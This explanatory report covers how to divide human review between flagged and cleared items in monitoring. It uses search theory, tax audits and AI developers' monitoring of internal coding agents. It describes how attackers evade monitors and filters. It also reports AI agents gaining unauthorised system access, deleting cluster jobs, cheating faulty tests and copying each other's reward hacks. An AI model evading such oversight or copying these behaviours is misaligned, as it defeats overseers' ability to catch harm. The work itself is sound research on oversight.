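To apply this to the running example, suppose a million accounts each send one item a week and exactly one account is harmful. The monitor has an 80% chance of flagging that account, and it gives each account the same verdict every week. Reviewers read 2,000 items a week.

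| Plan | Weekly reviews of flagged accounts | Average weeks to find a flagged target | Average weeks to find a cleared target | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts only | 2,000 | 5 | Never | None, since the search may never end |
| In proportion to risk | 1,600 | 6 | 2,475 | 500 |
| Square root of risk | 336 | 30 | 595 | 143 |
| Uniform | 20 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The square-root plan puts about five sixths of the reviews on cleared accounts, although the target has only a 20% chance of being among them. Slow searches raise the average waiting time a lot, and the slowest are those for a target that the monitor has cleared.

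Keeping a record would be much better if one review could settle whether an account was harmful. Reviewers could then check each account once, starting with the flagged ones, and would find the target in about 53 weeks on average.

### Meng's objection

In 2010, Press published a version of the rule for a checkpoint that can pick M people at a time. This version multiplies the probabilities by M. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, shows that it fails at both extremes. If the checkpoint can pick only one person, it should pick the riskiest, but the formula gives everyone a chance of being picked. If it can pick many, the formula can give some people a probability above one.

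Screeners can easily repair the second fault by checking everyone whose selection probability would reach one, then dividing the remaining checks among the others by the square-root rule. The first fault comes from the goal, because minimising the average time to find someone makes sense only if there will be more chances to find them. Screeners have only one chance to stop a terrorist from getting a bomb onto a plane, so they should minimise the probability of escape on that occasion. For a fixed set of risks, that means checking the M riskiest people.

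Meng gives an example with 880 passengers and 220 checks. Forty passengers each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the terrorist, 200 each have a 1 in 400 chance, and 640 each have a 1 in 6,400 chance. Checking the riskiest 220 leaves a 15% chance that the terrorist escapes. The square-root rule leaves a 33.75% chance, and uniform sampling leaves a 75% chance.

If the same 880 people come through repeatedly, the square-root rule does better at first. After five rounds, the chance that the target has escaped every check is about 7% under the square-root rule and 24% under uniform sampling. From the fifteenth round on, uniform sampling does better, because the square-root rule picks each low-risk person only half as often as uniform sampling does. Meng shows that the plan with the lowest probability of escape also gets closer to uniform as the number of rounds grows.

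Sampling with replacement, where reviewers may pick the same source again, suits an audit only under three conditions. The source must keep reappearing. One clean review must leave open whether the source is harmful, either because nobody records the result or because the source may cause harm later. The organisation must also be able to tolerate some harm before it finds the source. These conditions hold for a company looking for an employee who steals a little every month. They don't hold for a team looking for one disastrous transcript in last week's stream, and the team has no reason to read the same transcript twice.

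Neither rule accounts for targets changing their behaviour in response to it. Meng acknowledges that terrorists may exploit any plan that isn't uniform. If attackers can lower their own risk scores, the probabilities in the formula are out of date as soon as the attackers learn the plan.

### Attackers whom audits cannot deter

Deterrence requires the chance of getting caught to exceed

gain / (gain + penalty),

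as Avenhaus shows. With a 0.2% chance of review, the penalty for a single act has to be more than 499 times the gain. For a campaign of 100 acts that pays off only if all of them go unnoticed, it has to be about 4.5 times the total gain. For 1,000 acts, less than a fifth of the gain is enough.

A single catastrophic act is the worst case. If the attacker gives up nothing by making the act look safe, it gets past a budget of 2,000 reviews 99.8% of the time, and bringing that down to 50% would take 500,000 reviews. The threat of punishment may not deter an attacker who expects to be dead or out of reach afterwards. No way of dividing a small audit budget will protect against such an act, so an organisation that fears one has to change the default action, for example by holding the most dangerous kinds of request until someone approves them, whatever their score.

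Under the formula, only certain detection would deter attackers who face no penalty for being caught. Random audits can't deter them and will catch them only occasionally. The choice then depends on which reviews catch more harmful items, and reviewing flagged items catches more unless over 98.75% of harmful items are disguised.

Others try again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a company that can respond to a sanction by redesigning a harmful practice, so that the regulator has to detect it afresh. If the regulator's investment in AI monitoring is below a threshold, more monitoring may produce more cases without reducing the harm, because the company keeps redesigning. Above the threshold, the company gives up once the regulator has caught it. AI tools that make redesign cheaper raise the threshold. When people have to review what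 the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as the detection rate, because they take up time that reviewers need for each new version.

Catching a harmful item is worth much more if it prevents the next attempt. Closing the attacker's account or removing an agent's access may do that, while deleting only the item leaves the attacker free to send a better-disguised one.

### Harm that comes in harmless pieces

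An attacker may also divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. von Stengel gives the example of a country that diverts small amounts of nuclear material and gains the most once it has enough for a bomb. The inspector usually doesn't know how much material is already missing, but doesn't need to in this model, because the best inspection schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left.

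But his inspectors recognise every theft they see, whereas a reviewer who reads one small piece of a larger plan may find nothing wrong with it. Suppose the million items come from 10,000 accounts with 100 items each, and one account has spread a harmful project over all 100 of its items. If reviewers read 2,000 random items, they have an 18% chance of seeing at least one piece of the project. If they instead read every item from 20 random accounts, they have only a 0.2% chance of picking the right account, but they will see the whole project if they do.

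Reading separate items is still better if reviewers recognise a single piece as suspicious more than about 1% of the time, and reading whole accounts is better below that rate. Reviewers can also read separate items first, then open the full history of any account that seems slightly odd. With half the budget for each step, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a piece of the project and can follow up on 10 accounts. They then only need to notice that the piece is odd among 1,000 items, which is much easier than proving harm from that piece alone.

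### Disguises that fool the reviewer too

An item made to look safe to the monitor may also look safe to a person. If reviewers recognise a disguised item only a quarter of the time, each review of a cleared item gives a quarter of the protection. When disguising an item has no drawback for the attacker, the organisation has to review cleared items at four times the rate of flagged ones to make both equally risky for the attacker. The chance of catching any one attack drops from 0.2% to about 0.05%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one catch falls from 86% to 40%.

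Press also extends the square-root rule to reviewers who may fail to recognise the target. If they recognise person i with probability sᵢ, the average number of draws is the sum of pᵢ / (qᵢsᵢ), and the best qᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ). This rule gives more checks to people who are harder to recognise, because the reviewers search until they find the target and have to make up for failed checks. The marginal rule for a single review gives these people lower priority, because a team with one chance should look where it is most likely to succeed.

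Press's extension assumes that each look is an independent chance to notice something. That may be true if the first reviewer was tired or in a hurry. If the item contains no sign that a person could notice, a hundred reviews will do no better than one. Seeded test items can show how often reviewers see through disguises the organisation already knows about, but not how often they see through unknown ones.

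*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind for AI systems. If a system can make every distinction its evaluator makes, it can behave exactly like a harmless system wherever the evaluator looks. The evaluator then can't tell the two apart by watching its behaviour, however much it watches. The system doesn't need to be more capable than the evaluator in general. Harder tests don't remove the limit, because they change what the system does, not what the evaluator can distinguish.

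An audit team can respond by giving reviewers evidence that the attacker can't shape or doesn't expect them to check. For example, comparing an agent's report with independent records of which files the agent changed gives reviewers a chance to find out whether the report is true, while reading the report alone only lets them judge whether it is plausible.

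## Dividing the budget and revising the division

An organisation that wants to catch harmful items and also learn how many it misses has to split its audit budget, because reviews that serve one purpose do little for the other. It can build the split in seven steps:

1. Fix the default action. What happens to an item that nobody reviews determines which mistakes a review can correct.
2. Rank the flagged items by the value of a review, not by score alone. An item with a middling score that could do great damage may belong above a near-certain but trivial one.
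3. Run a second scorer over the cleared items and list the ones it finds most suspicious. If it costs too much to run on everything, start with the items just below the threshold.
4. Set aside some reviews for a random sample of the remaining cleared items, and write down each item's chance of selection.
5. Plant seeded test items. Remove those meant for the monitor once it has scored them, so that they don't use up reviews, and leave a few in the reviewers' piles to test the reviewers.
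6. Record the result of every review, including dismissals, along with the item's score, the reason for choosing it, the reviewer and the time taken.
7. Compare what the last few reviews in each group achieved, and move reviews to where they are worth more.

### Splitting 2,000 reviews

Suppose that flagged items in the running example pass unless a reviewer confirms they are harmful, that all harmful items do equal damage, and that reviewers make no mistakes. The top 1,500 flagged items include 60 of the 80 harmful ones, and the next 500 include 6. (This ranking is slightly better than the one assumed earlier, which put 60 in the top 2,000.) A second scorer disputes 300 of the cleared items, and those 300 include 8 of the monitor's 20 misses.

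| Plan | Flagged items | Disputed cleared items | Random cleared items | Harmful items found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged only | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Flagged and disputed | 1,700 | 300 | 0 | 70 |
| Flagged, disputed and random | 1,500 | 300 | 200 | 68 |

Among the 500 flagged items at the bottom of the queue, 1 in 83 is harmful, compared with 1 in 38 of the disputed items. Moving 300 reviews from these flagged items to the disputed ones therefore catches 8 harmful disputed items but misses about 4 harmful flagged ones.

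This depends on a very good second scorer. Harm is about 1,300 times as common among the items it disputes as among cleared items in general. If the scorer had to dispute 3,000 items to catch the same 8 misses, the team would find fewer than one miss on average by reviewing 300 of them, and should keep reading flagged items instead.

Reviewers would find a miss in the 200 random reviews only about once every eight years, because the other 989,621 cleared items hold just 12. If they checked 200 more flagged items instead, they would find about 2.4 more harmful items a week, or 125 a year.

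Reviews of cleared items show little at first. By the rule of three, a clean weekly sample of 200 shows only that the miss rate among cleared items is below 1.5%, which would allow nearly 15,000 misses a week. After a year of clean samples, or 10,400 reviews, the limit falls to about 0.03%, or 285 misses a week. Even if the monitor flags 80 harmful items every week, its recall could still be as low as 22%.

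The yearly figure also assumes that the stream does not change. If a new kind of harm appears in October, the clean samples from January to September provide no evidence about it. A team that expects change could pool only the last 13 weeks, which gives a limit of about 0.12%.

The main reason to keep the random sample is that it could catch a large failure nobody has thought to test for. Suppose a new kind of harm appears and both scorers clear 2,000 such items a week. The 200 random reviews have a one in three chance of finding one in the first week and an 80% chance within four weeks. If such a failure has a 1% chance of occurring each year and would last ten weeks longer without the sample, the sample prevents an average of 200 misses a year, more than the 125 finds given up to keep it. An organisation that thinks such a failure is much less likely, or expects to hear about it quickly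 from outsiders, could reasonably use a smaller sample.

If the system blocks flagged items automatically, the team should instead read the disputed items first, then weigh the value of releasing false alarms against that of a larger random sample. If attackers know the audit plan and can easily look safe, 200 random reviews are far too few to deter them.

The best checks for measuring harm may also differ from those for measuring how many items are harmful. *Hidden Tails* (2026) considers the average loss in the worst cases, which can take a range of values when many outcomes are unknown. To narrow that range, the best plan ranks checks by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. This ranking has the same form as the marginal rule, but a check can score well on it even if it finds nothing harmful.

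### Learning only from flagged items

Developers can use reviewers' verdicts to retrain a monitor. If reviewers read only flagged items, the retraining data will include the monitor's false alarms but none of its misses.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the monitor flags 76 of 80 harmful items of a familiar kind and 4 of 20 of an unfamiliar kind. Retraining on reviewers' verdicts will mostly improve its ability to tell familiar harm from false alarms. The team will see its precision rise, but it may still clear 16 of the 20 unfamiliar items each week. If the developers also label every unreviewed item as harmless, retraining may even lower the scores of those 16. The monitor can learn about the unfamiliar kind only if that kind resembles something reviewers see.

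*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) models this difficulty. A learner decides whether to eat each apple and finds out whether it was good only by eating it. Eating a bad apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out which of the apples it threw away were good. In an audit, eating an apple corresponds to reviewing an item, and the good apples correspond to the harmful items.

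Suppose there are 10,000 apples, 100 each of 100 varieties, and at most one variety is good. Eating one apple of each variety shows which one, if any, is good, and means eating at most 100 bad apples. Skipping a variety avoids one bad apple but risks throwing away 100 good ones. With a million apples, 1,000 each of 1,000 varieties, the same plan means eating up to 1,000 bad apples. The number of bad apples eaten grows with the square root of the total number of apples, so these mistakes become a smaller share of the total but never stop.

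Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner who can choose which apple to consider next, as an auditor can. They prove that, even with this freedom, mistakes still grow with the square root of the number of apples if any one of an unlimited number of varieties might be the only good one. In easier problems, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit or grows at most logarithmically. In the hardest, it grows in proportion to the number of apples, so the error rate does not fall toward zero.

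This is a reason for an audit team to read some cleared items of every kind it can distinguish, such as every type of task or customer. When only a few items of a kind are harmful, finding one harmless item doesn't show that the rest are harmless, so real audits are harder than the apple example. Nearly all the early methods for this problem chose at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a fixed rule can also work, but an attacker could predict one, so random choice is safer for an audit.

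Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe a similar difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so outcomes are known only for defendants the judge chose to release. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this to verification bias in medicine. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls learning from the accepted cases alone a naive solution, and also considers the problem that a policy can change how people behave.

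One-sided feedback can also make a better monitor look worse. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. Suppose reviewers have read all the old monitor's flags and confirmed 80 harmful items. A new monitor flags 75 of those and all 20 harmful items the old one missed, so its recall is 95% instead of 80%. But measured only on the 80 confirmed items, its recall is 94%, while the old monitor's is 100%. To compare them fairly, reviewers have to read a sample of the items that only the new monitor flags.

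### How much exploration is enough

Researchers studying fraud and industrial faults have tried several ways to reserve some reviews for learning. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claims may never learn the true pattern of fraud. The paper proposes picking claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud.

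If the scores in the running example were accurate, this rule would give about 400 of the 2,000 reviews to cleared items. But it would rarely select harmful items that the monitor had confidently cleared. If the monitor put a harmful item's probability of harm at 1 in 10 million, the item would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of review each week. A separate random sample of 200 gives every cleared item about a 1 in 5,000 chance of review, however low its score.

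*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) spends part of a fixed budget on exploratory checks, some of them random. It describes purely random selection as suboptimal because it may pick transactions that the classifier is already confident about. Checking those transactions is useful, however, for finding errors that the classifier made with confidence.

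The exact share of the budget given to exploration may matter less than giving it some share. *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring* (2024) tested exploration weights of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The method did worst at every budget level when the weight was 0. The three intermediate weights generally did best, with little difference between them.

### Targeted and random tax audits

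The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used both kinds of review for decades. Its operational audits mostly target returns that seem likely to understate the tax owed, and focus on specific issues. Its research audits examine a random sample of returns almost line by line, and the IRS samples some groups of taxpayers more heavily than others.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS uses the research audits both to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and to train the formula that scores individual returns for operational audits. The IRS does not train the formula on the results of operational audits. This wastes some information but protects the formula from one-sided feedback, because it learns from returns that nobody suspected.

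The random sample has shrunk as resources have declined. According to a 2024 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS selected about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 but only 4,000 for 2021. It chose 1,500 of the 4,000 by a method that gave every return a chance of selection. The other 2,500 were returns that AI models rated likely to produce a large change in tax. The sample used to include over 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500. The IRS is exploring ways to fill such gaps with data from operational audits.

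Even a close examination misses a great deal. For 2014 to 2016, research audits put underreporting by individuals at $145 billion a year. The IRS raised this to $278 billion by comparing examiners and estimating what the best of them would have found. The adjustment can't include anything that every examiner overlooks. In a pilot study, specialists in wealthy taxpayers' returns generally identified different problems than the usual examiners did, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower if examiners sometimes report errors that aren't there.

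A random sample goes out of date as well. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, notes that the projection for 2022 still drew on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and that the update due in autumn 2025 has been delayed. The IRS adjusts the old data to match newer returns, but this may miss new kinds of evasion.

### One set of audits for both purposes

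Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate the tax gap. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they already knew what every audit would find. Each year, they used a selection method to choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. After a one-year delay, they used the results to retrain the method's model and estimate the average underpayment. They repeated this 20 times with different subsets of the data.

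Adaptive Bin Sampling is a method for choosing which tax returns to audit. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in, and the method sorts the returns into bins by this prediction. It then picks a bin at random, favouring those with high predictions, and picks a return at random within it. Each return therefore has a known chance of selection, so the audit results can be weighted to give an estimate for all returns.

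In the table, bias is the average difference between the estimate and the truth, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimate across repetitions. An audit counts as "no change" if it brings in less than $200.

| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
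| Same audits, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling raised over three times as much revenue as random audits and almost as much as auditing only the highest predictions. The differences among the targeted methods were small enough to be due to chance.

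Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimate was right on average, but a single estimate could be far off. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 25% to 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 10% for adding a 10% random share and estimating from a model. The model-based estimate is the most accurate for a single year, but Henderson and colleagues still consider it unacceptable for many public agencies, which need a method that guarantees an unbiased estimate. Averaging the model-based estimate over several years would reduce its spread but not its bias.

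Auditing only the highest predictions raised the most revenue, which is some evidence against the fear that a system without exploration will soon miss errors it hasn't learned to predict. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the returns varied so much that the method explored by accident, and they warn that this might not happen in a larger population. The method also had an easier task than a monitor that looks for rare harm, because nearly half of the random audits in this study found something. Spending 10% of the budget on random audits, or 60 audits, would therefore find about 28 errors a year. In the running example, 200 random reviews of cleared items would almost always find none.

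### Signs that the split is wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders report harm that the monitor cleared | A blind spot | Search for similar cleared items, turn the reports into seeded items, and look for a second scorer that would have caught them |
| Reviews just below the threshold find more than reviews at the bottom of the flagged queue | The threshold is too high, or the ranking is poor | Lower the threshold, or move reviews to the items just below it |
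| The random sample includes a miss | A large blind spot, luck or a reviewer's error | Have a second person confirm it, then enlarge the sample for a while |
| Reviewers dismiss a rising share of flags | More false alarms, rarer harm, better disguises or careless reviewers | Re-read some dismissed flags before changing the split |
| The disputed items yield less than the last flagged items reviewed | The second scorer has got worse or makes the same errors as the monitor | Shorten its list or replace it |
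| Flags expire before anyone acts | Too many flags or too slow a process | Rank more strictly and cut steps from the review |
| Some items have no score | A gap in coverage | Score them, or sample them at random |

Because the team reads some groups far more heavily than others, it should compare finds per review instead of raw counts. It should also interpret a single find in the random sample cautiously. Each such find represents about 5,000 cleared items, so one would raise the estimate of misses in the running example from 8 to nearly 5,000 in one week.

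A rising share of dismissed flags is especially hard to interpret. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), from the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), examines a programme in which an AI model helped choose 82 returns from very large partnerships to audit. By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of the audits, and 33 of those (92%) had changed nothing, compared with 47% of audits of all partnership returns from the same tax year.

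The figure looks terrible, but it may improve because audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner. If all 43 audits still under way led to changes, the final share would be 42%. TIGTA seems right to suggest that the IRS may need to refine its selection models, but it is too early to conclude that the selection failed.

A better ranking can come with a higher share of dismissals. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes a pilot of another model that brought in more tax per audit hour but led to more audits that ended with no change. Finding fewer but larger errors may be worthwhile for the agency, but it means more audits of people who did nothing wrong.

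The IRS also ran the partnership programme's model only once, so it never considered 2,204 qualifying returns filed after February 2023. TIGTA warns that large partnerships could use this gap to avoid a layer of review. The missing returns were only 0.8% of the total, but the gap is more worrying than a random one because partnerships can exploit it deliberately.

In a separate project, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets did not add up. It rejected 182 of the replies and received no reply from another 163. It examined none of these 345 returns, partly because the legal deadline was approaching and two reviewers had checked each reply one after the other instead of at the same time. Flags that expire before an examination use up audit money without correcting anything.

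Reviewers' notes on flagged items can also show what the monitor misses. One IRS model suggests up to three issues to check on each individual return, and examiners can add others. TIGTA recommends looking for issues that examiners often add and that often lead to a change in tax, then teaching the model to recognise them. A monitoring team can do the same when reviewers find that a flagged item is harmful for a reason the monitor did not give, since similar items without the other warning signs are probably being cleared.

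The split should change gradually, because weekly results vary by chance. A group that holds 6 harmful items on average can easily hold 3 one week and 10 the next. In the worked split, about four weeks of results would usually show that the disputed items are a better use of reviews than the bottom 500 flagged ones.

The team can make that comparison only if it keeps reading some items from both groups. If it stops reading flagged items below the top 1,500, it can't tell whether that cutoff is in the right place. It could use 50 of its 1,500 flagged reviews on a random sample of the roughly 8,600 flagged items it would otherwise leave unread. It would find about six harmful items a year this way. If it began to find several a month, it would know that its ranking had become less accurate.

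## Judging whether an AI developer's review covers cleared transcripts

An organisation can check how it divides its reviews between flagged and cleared transcripts against its own records, but outsiders have only what it publishes. When an AI developer describes how it monitors its own agents, outsiders can learn the most by asking what evidence it has about the transcripts its monitor cleared. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about this kind of monitoring. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from internal agents that included both companies as well as Google and Meta.

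### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

In March 2026, OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads each agent's whole session, including its reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session ending. It then gives the session a category and a severity level. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic and read tens of millions of transcripts in five months.

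About 1,000 conversations, many from OpenAI's own red-teaming, raised moderate alerts, and safety and security staff reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 transcripts. Moderate alerts averaged roughly 46 a week, close to the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read.

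The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised a case that warranted one. OpenAI's main evidence for this from real traffic is that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

Suppose agents misbehave 200 times, 50 times obviously and 150 times subtly. Employees report 40 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 50 obvious cases and 30 of the subtle ones. It has flagged 100% of the cases employees reported, but its recall is 40% (80 out of 200).

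The number of reports matters too. If employees reported 10 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, its recall on cases like those could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it had flagged all of 100 reported cases, the lower limit would be 97%. Checking employee reports against the monitor's flags is useful because even one unflagged case would reveal a miss, but a weak monitor could easily pass this check when there are few reports.

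OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses things in open-ended real traffic. The monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

In a later exercise, METR found that coverage was less complete than the March figure might suggest. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The March figure covered only coding traffic, so both figures can be right. METR also found several ways agents could, in principle, have avoided the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked.

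Transcripts that no monitor reads get even less scrutiny than cleared ones. If a monitor catches 80% of the harmful transcripts it reads but reads only 75% to 94% of the traffic, it catches between 60% and 75% of all harmful transcripts. This assumes that harm is equally common in the traffic it doesn't read.

### What can happen after a flag

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are seeded items made to look like the work of a misaligned AI. GovAI's main criticism is that Anthropic reports the share of these attacks that the monitor flags, but not the share that a person sees. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it.

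The table follows 1,000 harmful transcripts through a review process with invented but plausible rates.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Harmful transcripts remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 810 | 90 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 80% | 648 | 162 |
| A reviewer recognises the harm and escalates it | 85% | 551 | 97 |

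This developer could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks, although the whole process catches only 55%. Of the 449 harmful transcripts the process misses, the monitor cleared only 90. A random sample of cleared transcripts would miss the other 359, so the developer should also sample transcripts that no monitor read, flags that the filters discarded, and flags that reviewers dismissed.

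GovAI recommends that developers publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little. In the example, the first three figures would be 90%, 72% and 85%, which an outsider could multiply to get the rate for the whole process, 55%.

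These disclosures would be valuable, but none covers how many cleared transcripts people have read. Synthetic attacks can test only for kinds of harm that someone has thought of. A developer should therefore also publish the number of cleared transcripts its staff read, how they chose them and what they found.

### Anthropic's evidence about its own filters

Anthropic published more about the later stages in its April 2026 report than OpenAI did in March. One of Anthropic's monitors reads what the agent wrote, and a second also reads the material the agent was given. The second monitor samples a quarter of the relevant exchanges from the most common agent tools. Longer transcripts are more likely to be sampled, and one with ten such exchanges has a 94% chance of having at least one read.

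A later stage discards 95% of the second monitor's flags. To test this stage, Anthropic added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, and the stage kept four. That 80% rate is close to the figure GovAI wants, but with only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic ran no such test on the later stage for the first monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring how the changes affect recall.

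The filters have discarded real incidents. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the review process. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the later stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. That priority may be sensible, but a count of only what researchers saw would have missed both incidents.

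The monitor's measured recall also depends heavily on the attack. The current version of the second monitor flagged all the synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour in one test, but almost none of the transcripts that used the best attack strategy a METR researcher devised. Anthropic believes that its models are unlikely to exploit such weaknesses competently unless someone tells them how. If that is right, the near-zero result matters less than it seems, but testing with planted attacks can't show how likely a model is to choose a particular strategy.

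Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. At the 55% rate from the table, the monitors would have a 91% chance of catching at least one of three independent attempts. But if the model succeeded because of a blind spot and used the same method each time, the monitors would be no more likely to catch the third attempt than the first. Anthropic also makes an exception for an attack whose first step changes the model to make later attacks less likely.

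### How close developers come to sampling cleared transcripts

Anthropic comes closest with the hand checks mentioned earlier, for which researchers chose some transcripts without using the monitor's scores. They spent tens of hours on these checks and "did not observe many important false negatives". The transcripts came from settings such as training and automated tests of the model's behaviour, not from employees' everyday use.

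This result is hard to interpret without the number of transcripts read. If the researchers spent 40 hours at five minutes per transcript and chose a third of the transcripts at random, they read about 160 random transcripts. Even if they found no misses in those, the miss rate could have been as high as 1.9%, and "not many" may mean that they found some.

Neither OpenAI's March account nor Anthropic's April report gives the share of cleared transcripts from everyday internal use that people read. At OpenAI, that share appears to be zero by design, because people see only the interactions that the monitor flags as problematic.

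An AI developer can discover a gap in its review by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

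Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests, but had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

The same post describes mistakes by human reviewers. Automated monitors had flagged some training environments (the simulated tasks on which Anthropic trains its models) because models could cheat in them or because they had other faults. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

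### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is, the report acknowledges that offline monitoring does not cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

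They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore have good reason to be cautious about published detection rates, even from a developer that discloses more than most.

METR's review could not establish how much the monitors miss, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

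METR will have much better access when it investigates the four security incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. So METR could draw its own random sample of cleared transcripts, which would be stronger evidence than one chosen by the developer.

### A miss that other agents copy

AI agents often read and build on each other's work, so misbehavior that a monitor misses in one transcript can have effects beyond it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

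When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These results help estimate the loss in the marginal rule. Suppose six other agents see a cheat that an automated check has accepted. At Vaid's rates, they would produce about 5.4 more cheats than if they had seen honest work, so the loss from missing the original cheat equals the loss from 6.4 separate cheats.

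This doesn't justify reading cleared items at random in the running example. If flagged items pass by default, a miss would have to be 393 times as bad as a flagged hit, and other agents could copy an unread flagged cheat just as easily as a cleared one. If the system blocks flagged work and hides it from other agents, only missed cheats spread. Random review would then be justified if the original cheat alone were about 7,700 times as bad as a wrongly blocked item, down from 49,100 times.

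Reviewing a cheat after it has been accepted only partly stops other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. Reviewers who confirm a cheat should therefore remove it from the shared record, since marking it as rejected leaves the method visible.

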